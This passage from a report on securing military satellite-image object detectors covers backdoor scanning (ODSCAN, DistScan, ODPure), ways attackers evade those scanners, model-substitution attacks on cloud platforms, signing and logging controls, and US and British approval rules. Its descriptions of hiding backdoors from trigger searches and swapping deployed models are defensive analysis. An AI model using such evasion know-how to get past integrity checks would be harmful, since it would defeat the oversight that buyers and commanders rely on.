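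Trigger search, which the programme calls trigger inversion, was arguably the most successful approach. It adds a patch to some clean images and repeatedly adjusts the patch to push the model towards a particular wrong answer. If a small patch causes the same error on many images, the model may have a backdoor. The search takes much longer for detectors than for models that classify whole images, because a detector evaluates a huge number of possible boxes and classes. In one TrojAI round, existing scanners needed an average of 50 hours per model, but the limit was ten minutes.

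ODSCAN, a scanner that one of the teams designed for object detectors, cuts the time to a few hundred seconds by concentrating on the most suspicious pairs of classes and on promising boxes. In a test on 594 models, 304 of them clean, it was right 94% of the time, compared with 61% for scanners adapted from image classification. If only one in 100 models had a backdoor, rather than almost half as in the test, about 14% of the scanner's alarms would be correct at the same error rate.

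Many false alarms came from natural flaws, such as the reliance on backgrounds described earlier. Some patches fool models that have no planted backdoor more than half the time. The triggers that ODSCAN recovered from poisoned models often worked only 50% to 70% of the time, so natural flaws and backdoors can be hard to tell apart. The distinction matters less for targeting, because an adversary who discovers a natural flaw can use it too. A buyer should treat a model as defective if a patch reliably hides launchers from it, whether or not anyone planted the flaw.

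An attacker has several ways to defeat a trigger search. ODSCAN looks for patches that turn one class into another. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* reports that ODSCAN does not work reliably against attacks that disturb a whole scene. ODSCAN would probably also miss a trigger made of ordinary objects arranged in a certain way. One TrojAI team showed that an attacker who controls training can shape a backdoor so that the usual search no longer finds it. Backdoors that work only some of the time may also be harder to find. In one round with language models, the best scanners had perfect scores on strong backdoors, but at least one fell to roughly chance on weaker ones. In another round, the weaker backdoors made little difference to the scores.

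### Comparing models and retraining them

A second model, trained on data from other suppliers, is unlikely to have the same backdoor. The buyer can run both models on incoming images and examine the cases where they disagree. The NSA and its partners recommend combining several distinct models for this reason. But two models are less independent than they appear if both developers started from the same pretrained model or used the same public dataset.

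Most disagreements will be ordinary errors. If two detectors each independently miss 10% of launchers, they will disagree on 18% of launchers (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). An analyst therefore has to look for a pattern, such as one detector repeatedly missing launchers under the same kind of cover.

A buyer without a second model can make comparison models from the suspect one. In a successful TrojAI method, researchers trained several "student" models to imitate the original and tested for differences, which were larger when the original had a backdoor.

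Retraining on trusted data may weaken a backdoor, but Reese and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet guarantee its complete removal. A buyer who doesn't know the trigger also has no direct way to check whether the retraining worked. Finding the trigger makes that check possible, and the trigger can also be used in the retraining itself. In an experiment on language models, a TrojAI team retrained the models with the triggers it had recovered, and the attack success rate fell from 98.7% to 5.8%. Training again from random weights on trusted data removes whatever the model supplier planted, but few buyers have enough trusted data to do it.

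### How well these checks work on satellite images

In *Detecting trojans in satellite imagery AI applications*, Vaidyanathan and Danet (2022) tested a way to find backdoors in models that classify land use in satellite images. Their method uses a generative network and makes no firm assumptions about the trigger's size or pattern, or about the model's design. It was 89% accurate. They demonstrated it only on classification, though they write that the results "can easily be extended" to object detection. TrojAI's results suggest that the extension is not easy, since the scanners adapted from classification were right on only 61% of object detectors.

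Other tests on satellite images were less encouraging. Brewer and colleagues' *Susceptibility & defense of satellite image-trained convolutional networks to backdoor attacks* (2022) tested two methods that look for unusual activity inside the model and found them generally ineffective. The attack's success rate ranged from 0% to 100%, depending largely on which classes it targeted. Islam and colleagues tried eight well-known defences on land-use models that use 13 spectral bands, and all eight had difficulty. Most such defences come from work on colour photographs and assume that a trigger appears in every band, so a trigger placed in only some bands is harder to catch.

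Published success rates for defences in general are probably too optimistic. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences. Researchers had tested more than 73% of the defences on MNIST or CIFAR-10, which contain tiny pictures of handwritten digits and everyday objects. They had rarely tested against clean-label attacks, and almost never against an attacker who knew about the defence. When Abad and colleagues repeated some of the tests under harder conditions, the defences did substantially worse. A buyer should therefore ask for a trial on overhead images, with backdoors planted by people who know which check they have to evade.

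### Checks through a paid interface

A buyer who can only submit images and receive detections can still test the model on scenes with known contents. The scenes should include ordinary vehicles and things an adversary could use as a trigger, such as tarpaulins, roof markings, nets and unusual arrangements of vehicles. The buyer can easily add these digitally, then recreate the most suspicious cases on a training area and photograph them. But 50 coverings, 20 arrangements and 10 backgrounds already make 10,000 scenes, and the real trigger may not be in any of them. A dishonest supplier could also recognise a fixed test set and return correct answers for it, so the buyer should vary the scenes and mix them with normal orders.

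Buying detections of the same image from a second supplier works like comparing two models, but both suppliers might keep their training data secret. Monitoring the output over time is less useful. NSA and its partners suggest that abrupt changes are more likely to indicate an attack and gradual ones a change in the incoming data, but a backdoor present in the model from the first day need not cause either kind of change until its trigger appears.

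If the supplier also shares how many training labels belong to each class, the buyer can run another check. A detector generates many candidate boxes before software removes the duplicates. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* presents DistScan, which compares the mix of classes among these candidates with the mix in the training labels. A large difference suggests a backdoor, even if none of the images contains the trigger. DistScan classified 97% of 288 detectors correctly, but with a threshold chosen to give the best result on those same detectors. The researchers tested only attacks on whole scenes and kept only models whose accuracy almost vanished when the trigger was present. A backdoor that hides one type of vehicle would probably shift the mix much less. A dishonest supplier could also adjust the class counts to match the model.

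### ODPure, step by step

ODPure needs only the ability to submit images. Zeng, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *ODPure*, start from the observation that real objects lose detail at a fairly even rate as an image gets worse, whereas a trigger may survive one kind of damage and stop working after another. The method has four steps:

1. Software makes 45 damaged copies of the image, using 15 kinds of damage (such as blur, noise and artificial snow) at three strengths.
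2. An image-generating model restores each copy. It has learned what ordinary pictures look like, so it tends to rebuild real objects but not an unnatural pattern.
3. The detector processes all 45 restored copies.
4. Software groups boxes that have the same class and nearly the same position. It discards groups with too few boxes (the minimum is about ten) and keeps the box with the highest confidence score from each of the others.

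Suppose a trigger makes the detector miss a launcher. If the trigger stops working in 18 of the copies, the detector may draw a box around the launcher in each of them, and the launcher then appears in the result. If a trigger instead creates a false launcher that shows up in only six copies, it is left out of the result.

Zeng and colleagues tested ODPure on two types of detector and two sets of everyday photographs, after poisoning 10% to 30% of the training images. Their main trigger was a chessboard pattern. They also tried a plain white square, to imitate an attacker who knows how the defence works:

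| Effect of the trigger | Chessboard: attack success before → after ODPure | White square: before → after ODPure |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong class | 88–95% → 2–17% | 82–95% → 53–73% |
| Missing object | 69–100% → 19–28% | 50–96% → 24–56% |
| Invented object | 65–100% → 0% | 74–93% → 37–57% |

With the chessboard, the detectors' accuracy (mAP50) after ODPure was never more than three points below that of clean models. Without the restoration step, the attack that made objects disappear still succeeded 88% to 95% of the time.

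The white-square result is more worrying for satellite images because an adversary can lay out a white sheet more easily than a detailed pattern. A plain square has little texture for the damage to destroy, and the restoration model may restore it as part of the scene. A sticker that looked like a real object had intermediate success rates of 7% to 46% after ODPure.

Nobody has shown that ODPure works on overhead images. Its restoration model fills in likely detail, so it could erase a truck six pixels long or turn a rock into one. ODPure would be safer as an alarm, with an analyst looking at the original image whenever its result differs from the detector's normal output.

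ODPure is also slow. It takes about 15 seconds per image on one graphics card, so the million tiles in the earlier search for launchers would take 174 days. The 1,180 tiles with detections would take only about five hours, but they may not include tiles where a trigger has hidden a launcher. An operator who cannot process everything should therefore include all the tiles from the most important sites, even those without detections. On a paid interface, the 45 copies also multiply the number of queries, and possibly the bill, by 45.

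### Rights to evidence

Many of these checks are possible only if the buyer negotiates access before signing. The contract can require the supplier to name its datasets, pretrained models and labelling firms, to provide class counts and candidate boxes, and to accept unannounced test images. If the supplier will not release the weights, an independent evaluator might search the model for triggers on the supplier's premises.

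NSA and its partners advise buyers to strongly consider requiring a formal certificate that the data and models are free from known compromised data. A supplier that has never looked for poisoning can truthfully sign one, so the buyer should also ask how many images the supplier had relabelled, what the screen flagged, who reviewed the flags and how many deliberately altered images those reviewers caught.

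## Protecting the cloud service from intrusion

The checks described so far apply to one model file. If an intruder later replaces that file, or alters the images it receives or the detection boxes it produces, the buyer can no longer rely on the earlier test results, and the commander's map may show no sign of the change.

### Five places to protect

| Place | What an intruder could cause | Main control | Possible sign of tampering |
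|---|---|---|---|
| Image store | The detector processes an altered image, or an old image with a new date | The imagery firm signs each image together with its time and position | A signature fails, or the shadows do not fit the recorded time |
| Training labels | The next version of the model learns from false labels | Developers sign every change and keep a fixed copy for each training run | One account makes many edits, or edits at odd hours |
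| Model file | A different model runs, perhaps an old version with a known fault | The server checks a signature and a list of approved versions at every start | The hash is unexpected, or scores on known scenes change |
| Serving system | The right model runs with the wrong settings | Two people approve and sign each change of settings | The number of boxes jumps or falls without a change in the images |
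| Results feed | Boxes disappear, move or change class after the detector has finished | The service signs its results and the map software checks them | The service and the map show different counts |

False labels have no effect until the developer retrains the model, so there is some time to find them, but changes at the other four places can affect the next image.

The serving system is the easiest of these to overlook, because an intruder there can change the results without altering the model. In the earlier example of an airfield with 40 aircraft, raising the confidence threshold from 0.3 to 0.7 reduced the number of aircraft found from 36 to 28. That change would not alter the model file or its hash. The serving system also holds the list that turns the model's class numbers into words. If an intruder swapped the entries for "launcher" and "truck", every launcher the model identified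 would appear on the map as a truck.

### Two ways to end up with someone else's model

Developers often download pretrained models from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. Each model's full name combines the publisher's account name with the model's own name. If the publisher deletes its account, anyone can register the account name again and upload a different model under the same full name.

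Saraf and Balassiano (2025), of Palo Alto Networks' security research team Unit 42, report in *Model Namespace Reuse* that they found models whose publishers had deleted their accounts in the catalogues of two cloud services, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. For each service, they registered an abandoned account name and uploaded their own model under it. When they deployed the catalogue entry, the service fetched their model, and they gained access to the environment it was running in. They also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to models under names anyone could claim.

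A developer may get no warning that a model has been replaced. If the publisher deletes its account, downloads fail until someone claims the name, and the developer will probably notice. But if the publisher first moved its models to a new account, Hugging Face redirects requests to the new address. Downloads keep working until someone registers the old name, and then the same request returns that person's model.

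Google now scans its catalogue every day and blocks models whose publishers no longer exist. Saraf and Balassiano say the risk remains for anyone who fetches models by name alone. They recommend requesting one exact version, keeping a checked copy in storage the user controls, and searching code for references to outside models, including in comments and default settings.

The other weakness affected developers who uploaded their own models. If a user did not choose a storage location, versions 1.139.0 and 1.140.0 of Google's Vertex AI software for the Python programming language used one with a predictable name. The software checked whether that location existed but not who owned it. Hadad (2026) explains in *Pickle in the Middle* that an outsider who already owned the location could replace the uploaded model in the seconds before Google's service collected it. This could happen even when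 the user followed the normal procedure. The attack worked only if the user's default location did not yet exist in that region.

Google completed the fix in version 1.148.0, released on 15 April 2026. Updating the software does not repair a model that someone swapped earlier. A buyer whose supplier used an affected version to upload a detector should therefore ask the supplier to compare the running model's hash with the original file's.

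Both cases were demonstrations by researchers, who ran programs on the servers but did not change detections. They could run the programs because some model formats can carry a program that starts when the server loads the file. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) recommends formats that cannot carry programs and says they rarely have significant drawbacks. But a file that contains only weights can still be the wrong model, so the operator still needs to check where the file came from.

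### Intrusions at mapping and space organisations

The most relevant known intrusion involved ArcGIS, mapping software made by the American company Esri. In October 2025 the security firm ReliaQuest reported that a Chinese state-backed group called Flax Typhoon had kept access to a customer's private ArcGIS server for more than a year, according to CyberScoop. The group had turned one of the software's features into a web shell, a hidden way to send commands to a server, and the group's activity blended in with normal traffic.

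iTnews' *China-linked Flax Typhoon tweaked ArcGIS plugin to act as stealthy backdoor* adds that the intruders first took over an administrator's account on a portal facing the internet, and that their code also got into the backups. Restoring the server from one of those backups would have restored their access as well. An operator who suspects an intrusion should rebuild the service from signed files instead.

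ReliaQuest attributed the intrusion to Flax Typhoon with only moderate confidence. In *Understanding ArcGIS Server SOE Compromise*, Esri's Michael Young (2025) disputes any suggestion of a general flaw in ArcGIS. He writes that only one customer has confirmed the problem, that the intruders got in by other means, and that the attack depended on several settings that go against good practice. The case is therefore weak evidence about ArcGIS in general, but better evidence that an intruder can stay for a long time inside mapping software that its users trust. If the same thing happened to a detection service, someone would have to recheck a year of detections.

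Two other incidents are less closely related to detection. In 2024 an intruder at Maxar Space Systems, a satellite manufacturer, accessed employees' personal data. The breach did not affect the imagery business, which was a separate company. In December 2025 the European Space Agency confirmed a security incident on a few servers outside its corporate network. The agency used these servers for unclassified engineering work with outside partners. Personal data can help an intruder impersonate an employee, and engineering servers often hold program code and passwords for other systems, so either kind of breach could help an attacker reach a detector. None of the three intrusions is known to have altered a detector.

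### Signing the approved version

A hash lets a server check that it has loaded the file that testers approved. But the comparison is useless if the intruder can also change the stored hash. A digital signature deals with this problem:

1. After testing, the person who approves the release calculates a hash of the model together with its threshold, class list and image-processing settings.
2. That person signs the hash with a secret key, kept on a device that is not connected to the training or serving machines.
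3. At every start, the server recalculates the hash and uses a matching public key to check the signature. The public key can confirm a signature but cannot create one.
4. The server also checks that the version is on the current list of approved versions.
5. If any check fails, the server refuses to run the model and alerts someone outside the team that operates it.

Without the list in step 4, an intruder could bring back an old version of the model with a known fault, because its signature is still valid. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends keeping such a list and running a new test on every version before adding it. The server should also request an exact version, because if it requests "the latest", a supplier or an intruder can change which model it receives.

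Images and results need signatures too. The imagery firm can sign each picture as it leaves the firm's system, and the detection service can sign each set of boxes together with the hashes of the image and the model. The map software can then reject a set if someone has removed a box from it. It should also count the sets, because an intruder can delete a whole set without breaking any signature.

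A signature cannot show that the model was sound when the approver signed it, just as signed training records cannot show that the labels were true. The scheme also fails if the intruder steals the secret key. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (5 December 2026) reported weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet but named no algorithms, so a force cannot assume that its present signatures are safe. It should be ready to sign its models, images and logs again under the newer US post-quantum standards, which the companies say are unaffected.

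A buyer that can only use the model through a paid interface cannot calculate the model's hash. The supplier can send a hash with each result, but an intruder who controls the server can send the old hash while running a new model. The buyer therefore depends on an auditor with access to the server, or on tests with known scenes.

### Separate rights and protected logs

Signing works best if the people who train models cannot release them. Suppose 20 developers can each put a new model into service, and an intruder has a 2% chance of taking over any one account each year. If the accounts are independent, the chance that the intruder takes over at least one is 1 − 0.98^20, or about 33%. If a release also needs approval from one of three other people, the intruder must take over an account in each group, and the chance falls to about 2% (33% × 6%).

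That figure is too low if one administrator can reset everybody's password. An administrator account with its own 2% risk roughly doubles the total to 4%. This risk is realistic, since the intruders in the ArcGIS case took over an administrator's account. Release approval should depend on a physical key that the administrator cannot reset.

DoD (2025), a US Defense Department guide to cybersecurity for AI systems, recommends controls for developing models that include separation of duties and approval by two people. It also recommends integrity checks, records of where components came from, keeping earlier configurations and cryptographic protection for logs. System owners choose which of these controls suit their system, so a buyer cannot tell which ones are in place just from knowing that a supplier follows the guide.

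Logs should record who changed an image, label, model or setting, and when. A supplier's administrator can usually edit logs on the supplier's own machines, and so can an intruder using that administrator's account. The service should therefore send each entry immediately to storage that the buyer controls, where the supplier can add entries but not change or delete them. An intruder may still switch off logging, so an alarm should also go off if entries stop arriving.

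Reviewers need to compare the logs with the release register. If a log shows a new model on Tuesday and the register shows no approval, they know what to investigate. Without this comparison, the logs will mostly be useful after damage has occurred.

### Runs on scenes with known answers

Hashes and signatures protect files, but an intruder may change the service while it is running. The operator can check for this by regularly sending the same stored images through the normal processing route and comparing the detection boxes that reach the map with those produced when the service was approved.

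This test is much more sensitive than an accuracy test. The same model with the same settings should give almost the same scores each time, while a replacement with equal accuracy will still give many boxes slightly different scores, such as 0.88 instead of 0.91. The test can therefore reveal that someone has swapped in a model with a backdoor, even if no trigger appears in the scenes. It would miss a backdoor that was already in the approved model, because the stored answers come from that model.

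New processors or software updates can also shift scores a little. The operator needs to measure these shifts after planned changes and use them to set a tolerance, perhaps 0.01. If the tolerance is too tight, staff will get used to false alarms, and if it is too loose, they may miss a small change in the settings.

The test's frequency also matters, because if an intruder alters the service for two hours, a single daily run at a random time has only about an 8% chance (2/24) of falling within those hours. An hourly run would catch the change unless the intruder recognised the test images and had the original model process them. The operator should therefore vary the test images and mix them with normal orders, as in the tests for backdoors. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that the comparison is invalid if someone has tampered with the reference data, so the stored answers need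 the same protection as the model.

Some known scenes should contain no targets, to catch boxes an intruder might add, and others should contain many, to catch boxes an intruder might remove. The set should also cover every important class, because scenes containing only aircraft will not show that someone has swapped the labels "truck" and "launcher".

### US guidance and law

The NSA, which is part of the U.S. Defense Department, issued the Australian guidance jointly with agencies from Australia and six other countries and posted it as its own information sheet, according to TechInformed's *NSA and allies issue AI supply chain risk guidance*. The guidance covers training data, models, software, infrastructure, hardware and outside services, and is meant to help buyers decide what to ask and require of vendors.

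Its most useful advice for buyers of a detection service concerns contracts. Buyers can require audit rights, limits on the use of their data for training, separate storage locations and a plan for keeping the service running. They should also ask for an AI bill of materials, which lists the system's components, including its datasets and pretrained models. When someone finds a flaw in a component, buyers can then check whether their detector is affected without waiting for the supplier to tell them.

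According to the Defense Department guide, the military computers and software that host a model need an authorisation to operate, which is a formal acceptance of their security risk, but the model doesn't need its own. The model's developers supply security evidence, such as scan and test results, for the host system's file. Adding a model to an authorised system typically requires no new authorisation, though the authorising official can decide otherwise.

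This saves time when a detector needs frequent updates, but it can mislead a commander, because a detector on a fully authorised system can still miss most launchers in snow. DoD states that authorising officials are not responsible for a model's performance, although performance figures should inform their decisions.

In Section 1512 of the defence authorisation act for 2026, Congress gave the defence department 180 days from 18 December 2025 to adopt a security policy for AI that covers model tampering and supply-chain attacks. The section also required a report to Congress by 31 August 2026 on how well existing practices work. AGORA, a database of AI laws, reproduces the text as *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025).

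Section 1513 orders the department to write a security framework and to bind contractors to it through the procurement rules. The framework must cover data poisoning, tampering, theft and insider threats (AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513*, 2025). The rules would apply to firms that develop, deploy, store or host AI systems the department acquires. The department must weigh the benefits of the rules against slower development.

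It is less clear whether the rules would apply to a company that runs its own detector and sells the department only the detections, because the department has arguably acquired the AI system's output, not the system itself. A buyer should write the security requirements into the contract instead of relying on Section 1513.

The department had to update Congress on the framework by mid-June 2026. *Binders won't stop bullets*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece, later noted that the deadline had passed. The framework does not appear to be public yet, so for now buyers have advice but few binding rules written for AI.

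### Commercial, government and on-premises hosting

| | Commercial cloud | Government cloud | The force's own machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can change the service | The cloud company, the vendor and the customer's administrators | Usually the same kinds of people, under stricter rules on access and location | The force's administrators, and any contractors it lets in |
| Security work | Large specialist teams, with fast fixes | Specialist teams, though new features may arrive later | Depends on the force's own staff |
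| Capacity for a large search | High, and available at short notice | Usually high, with less choice | Limited to the machines already bought |
| Main security concern | Flaws and settings shared with many other customers | Reliance on an authorisation that may not cover the model's accuracy | Slow repairs and few people watching |

Commercial hosting has security advantages because a large provider can watch for attacks around the clock and fix a flaw for many customers at once, as Google did when it began scanning its model catalogue. But that flaw had also been present for many customers, and Google depended on outside researchers to find it. Customers also share machines and management software with strangers and may not know which settings the provider has chosen for them. A public cloud site may also come under physical attack, as Amazon's did in the Gulf.

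A government cloud is often a separate part of a commercial company's business, with its own facilities and restrictions on who may work there. The United States grades clouds by the sensitivity of the data they hold. According to DoD, the standard federal approval for cloud services is enough for public information, while sensitive unclassified information requires additional controls. These grades mainly cover the protection of data and machines, and do not guarantee that the vendor separates training from release or that anyone checks the model's signature.

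A force that runs the detector on its own machines has the most control over keys, logs and versions. It can also disconnect the machines from the internet, but it must then bring in images and updates another way and check each transfer. It also has to apply every security patch itself. Owning a server doesn't make it secure, since the ArcGIS server was private and the intruders still stayed for more than a year. A command that is short of administrators may be safer using a well-run cloud service.

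A force can also combine these options. In the earlier search of a million tiles, the detector flagged 1,180. The force could run the whole search in the cloud, then rerun the flagged tiles on its own machine, using a signed copy of the same model and images it has checked separately. If the boxes differ, someone may have changed the cloud service or its results. The force would need a contract that gives it a copy of the model, but the rerun takes little extra computing.

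Checking only the flagged tiles would expose false boxes and changed classes, but not missing boxes. Suppose an intruder removes 20 of the 180 correct detections. For a 95% chance of catching at least one removal, the force would have to rerun a random sample of about 14% of the unflagged tiles, or roughly 139,000. It would take less computing to rerun every tile from the few sites where a missed launcher would matter most.

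## Approving a model, updating it and withdrawing it

Someone has to decide what people may use a detector for, even if it has passed its accuracy tests, shown no sign of poisoning and run on a well-protected service. That decision applies to one version of the model, one use and one set of conditions, any of which can change within a week.

### An assurance case for a ship detector

An assurance case consists of a claim that a system is fit for a stated use, an argument for the claim and evidence for each step of the argument. The British Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) warns that without proper assurance a force may field a system before it is safe, or so late that the force misses valuable opportunities.

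The supplier usually has most of the evidence about training, while the customer knows how it will use the detector. CETaS, a research centre at the Alan Turing Institute in London, therefore proposed in *Assurance of third-party AI systems for UK national security* (2024) that the two sides write the assurance case together. The supplier would fill in a template describing the system, and contract clauses would oblige it to disclose more.

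Suppose a command wants a ship detector to tell analysts where to look at 12 ports. The claim might be: "Version 3.2, at a threshold of 0.3, on daylight images from provider A with 50-centimetre pixels, is good enough to direct analysts to ships over 40 metres long at these ports." The table sketches the argument and shows what happens to it if the command starts using the same detections to identify targets:

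| Step in the argument | Evidence for use as a cue | If used to identify targets |
|---|---|---|
| The detector finds most ships | It found 376 of 400 ships at ports kept out of training, so its recall is probably at least 91% | Holds for "ship", but does not show that the detector can tell a landing ship from a ferry |
| False detections cost little | Precision is 60%, and an analyst can dismiss a wrong box in about a minute | Fails, because two boxes in five are wrong and a strike on one could kill civilians |
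| A missed ship does limited harm | Analysts search every port by eye once a week | Fails if the missed ship is a ferry next to the target |
| Positions are good enough | Images arrive within three hours | Fails for moving ships, which cover more than 80 kilometres in that time at 15 knots |
| A person checks each box | An analyst looks at the image | Fails if the analyst has no evidence except the same image and the model's label |
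| The approved model is running | The server checks a signature at every start | Holds, though an adversary now has more reason to interfere |

The detector is useful as a cue despite its errors. If 200 ships are in port, it finds 188 of them and draws about 313 boxes, which take an analyst just over five hours to check.

Testing the detector on another 400 ships would not justify using it for targeting. For that, the command would need figures on how often the detector confuses one type of ship with another, a limit on the age of the image and a second source for each identification. The claim would also have to be narrower, for instance that a detection can be only part of the evidence for an identification.

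A supplier that wants to sell a detector and a command that wants to use it both have reason to leave out bad news. The approver can ask someone with no stake in the sale or the detector's adoption to list the ways the claim made for it could be false, and then check whether the evidence addresses each one.

### NGA's accreditation scheme

In September 2024 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) launched a pilot scheme, Accreditation of GEOINT AI Models (AGAIM), meant for the whole American geospatial intelligence (GEOINT) community. According to the agency's *NGA Launches GEOINT-specific Artificial Intelligence Model Accreditation Pilot* (2024), accreditation assesses how a programme develops and tests its models, and how robust those procedures are.

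Whitworth, the agency's director at the time, linked the scheme to positive identification, which he said determines whether the country is right or may have to apologise (DefenseScoop, *NGA launches new pilot program to standardize computer vision model accreditation*). He hoped the pilot would eventually lead to common standards across the Defense Department.

By May 2026 NGA was inviting companies to join a 90-day "computer vision model accreditation campaign" to validate their algorithms. SpaceNews' *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence* reports that firms with accredited models could have an advantage in bidding for government contracts, because buyers would consider those models vetted for operational use. The campaign is probably part of AGAIM, although the article does not mention AGAIM.

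NGA's public announcements contain no criteria or pass marks, and there appears to be no public list of models that were accredited or that failed. An outsider can't tell whether accreditation requires a minimum recall, a test in snow or a search for backdoors. Some secrecy is reasonable, since knowing the conditions in which a model failed would help an adversary. But a commander with the right clearance should ask for the results, because "accredited" could describe a model that works everywhere or one that works only in deserts and whose developers carefully documented that limit.

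The assessors' independence is also unclear. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) manages the development of the NGA Maven models, and its chief AI officer oversees AGAIM among other initiatives, according to the agency's *NGA announces Chief AI Officer*. At the time of that announcement, the officer also ran NGA's data and digital innovation directorate. A separate team may assess the models, but NGA has not said so in these announcements.

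Even strict accreditation would not show that any single detection is correct. If an accredited detector has a precision of 90% in the conditions of use and produces 400 detections in a week, about 40 of them will be wrong. The accreditation does not distinguish these from the rest, so someone has to check an individual detection to find out whether it is correct.

### The British rules

The main British rules are in Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936), the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024). They expressly cover software that detects, recognises or identifies objects for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance. Each use of AI gets a risk rating, based on how likely harm is and how serious it would be, and the rating determines who has to approve it:

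| Risk rating | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The ministry's Second Permanent Under Secretary, or ministers in exceptional cases |
| Major | A defence-wide body, such as the committee that approves investments |
| Moderate or minor | The organisation that holds the budget, such as the Army, which can delegate the decision |

The rating reflects the risk that remains when the safeguards work as intended. For a detector, the main safeguard is often the analyst. Suppose 10% of detections are wrong and the assessors assume that analysts catch 95% of these errors. Then 0.5% of all detections are errors that get through. If hurried analysts catch only 60%, the share rises to 4%, but the file still shows the old rating. The approver should ask for evidence of how many errors analysts catch at their real pace of work.

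JSP 936 also gives special attention to "AI in kinetic effects", meaning the use of physical force. It does not specify whether this includes a detector that only supplies information for a strike. The detailed toolkit for assessing ethical risk is in the second part of JSP 936. *Supporting Resources*, a page from an ethics tool developed with Dstl, describes that part as unavailable to the general public, so outsiders cannot work out what rating a particular detector should have.

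The most important requirement for detectors concerns operating conditions, which JSP 936 calls the operational design domain. The force must define the conditions in which the model has performed acceptably, test it at the edges of those conditions and monitor whether it is still operating within them. The force must also show that the system behaves safely when it receives input from outside those conditions. For example, the map software could mark every detection on snow-covered ground as "outside approved conditions" until testers have evaluated the model on snow.

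Models from outside suppliers must meet the same standard of confidence as the ministry's own. Teams must require suppliers to demonstrate their competence and justify any third-party software they use. The origin of all training and test data must also be documented, partly to guard against deliberate tampering. Those drafting contracts should consider access to the data and algorithms as well as the finished model. If the model comes from an ally, a British officer must be satisfied that it complies with British policy, so an NGA accreditation alone would not be enough.

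The ministry admits that it does not yet meet all of these demanding rules. In its cover note, it calls them in many ways an "aiming point", because many of the supporting tools were still in development.

### From rules to practice

In 2026 the ministry's Defence AI Centre published an AI Practitioner's Handbook to help teams apply JSP 936. Whittaker describes its two main templates in *AI and Defence*. A model card is a short record of a model's purpose, performance, risks and limitations, and a system card covers the larger system around it. The ship detector's model card would give the 94% recall measured in the test. Its system card would record that software cuts images into tiles, that a cloud company hosts the model and that one analyst checks 313 boxes a day. A reviewer needs both cards, because a change in any of these arrangements can make the detections less reliable without changing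 the model card.

The handbook treats assurance as a cycle that teams repeat during a system's life. Its chapter on law, ethics and governance was unfinished when Whittaker wrote.

Under JSP 936, each of the ministry's main organisations has a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who reports every year on the organisation's compliance. *Laying the Groundwork* summarises the first set of these reports and calls the ministry's practice "formative". The biggest problem in all the reports was a shortage of suitably qualified people. The officers also wanted more consistent contract terms, and *Laying the Groundwork* says the ministry is still turning general policy into guidance for specific uses. Because the ministry is assessing itself, the problems it admits deserve more weight than its praise.

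These senior officers make sure that a process exists, but they do not test or certify AI systems. Project teams and risk owners make most decisions about individual systems. A commander therefore cannot assume that anyone tested the detector just because an organisation has a Responsible AI Senior Officer.

NATO had no finished equivalent when Britain issued JSP 936 in November 2024, but its Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board was developing a certification standard for responsible AI. The Joint Air Power Competence Centre, which advises NATO, offers commanders practical guidance in *The JAPCC AI Handbook* (Chochtoulas and Nayyar, 2026). The handbook recommends rigorous validation and human oversight but does not approve any model.

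### The dispute over speed

Pierson argues that American approval procedures are harmfully slow. In Pierson's account, they treat a detector as finished software and freeze it on approval, while adversaries keep changing their equipment. Developers continually demonstrate new models, but few reach regular use. Pierson also thinks agencies hold AI to a higher standard than human analysts, because they expect a model to be accurate, explainable and resistant to manipulation all at once.

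Pierson proposes an authorisation that includes retraining, updates and performance monitoring from the start, supported by permanent facilities for labelling and testing. Pierson also wants clear doctrine on how people should handle a model's confidence scores and errors.

The US AI strategy of January 2026 goes further. In it, the Department of War (2026), as the Defense Department now calls itself, states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The strategy lists testing and certification among the "blockers" that may hold up new systems and sets up a board that can waive requirements not set by statute. If AGAIM is only agency policy, the board could presumably waive that too. In Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth says the department now treats such barriers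 as operational risks.

The strategy also sets a target of using the latest models within 30 days of their public release. The target applies to frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose systems from AI companies, and not to object detectors, but the pressure for speed is likely to reach detectors too. A new NGA office aims to cut the time it takes to field commercial tools, including computer vision, to weeks or days, according to ISS Tracker's *National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency to open programs to more vendors*. A 90-day accreditation does not fit that schedule unless analysts start using a tool before it is accredited. In June 2026 the British Defence Secretary and senior colleagues also wrote to staff about adopting AI faster than adversaries (the Ministry of Defence's *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026)).

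Delaying an update to a model can be risky. Suppose an adversary repaints its 200 launchers and the detector's recall falls from 90% to 60%. Each search then misses 80 launchers instead of 20 until an updated model arrives. A command that waits three months for approval spends that time using a detector that performs worse than it did in testing.

Pierson also has a point that detectors are held to a stricter standard than analysts. Few commands know how often their analysts misidentify a vehicle, and it makes little sense to reject a detector for making errors that people make more often. JSP 936 partly reflects this reasoning, since it allows a team to argue that an AI system is no riskier than the people or equipment it replaces.

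But a detector can pose more risk than an analyst with the same error rate. An analyst who searches 500 empty tiles a day and wrongly marks 0.1% of them makes one false report every two days. A detector with the same rate makes about 1,000 in the earlier search of a million tiles. Its errors are also more likely to repeat. If one analyst mistakes a fuel tanker for a launcher, a colleague may well notice, but a model with that weakness will tend to make the same mistake at every site. These are reasons to hold a detector to a stricter standard than one analyst, at least when its output can lead to a strike.

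Slower approval also gives testers time to find conditions that the developer overlooked, and an approver independent of the project can reject the model. The strategy's measures of success, which include deployment speed, update cycle length, usage and effect on the mission, could weaken that independence. None of these is expressly an error rate, so a program manager could do well on the first three with a detector that often mislabels trucks.

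### Which changes need a new test

Updates make both positions harder to defend. A model gets worse as the world changes if nobody may update it, but each update creates a new, untested model.

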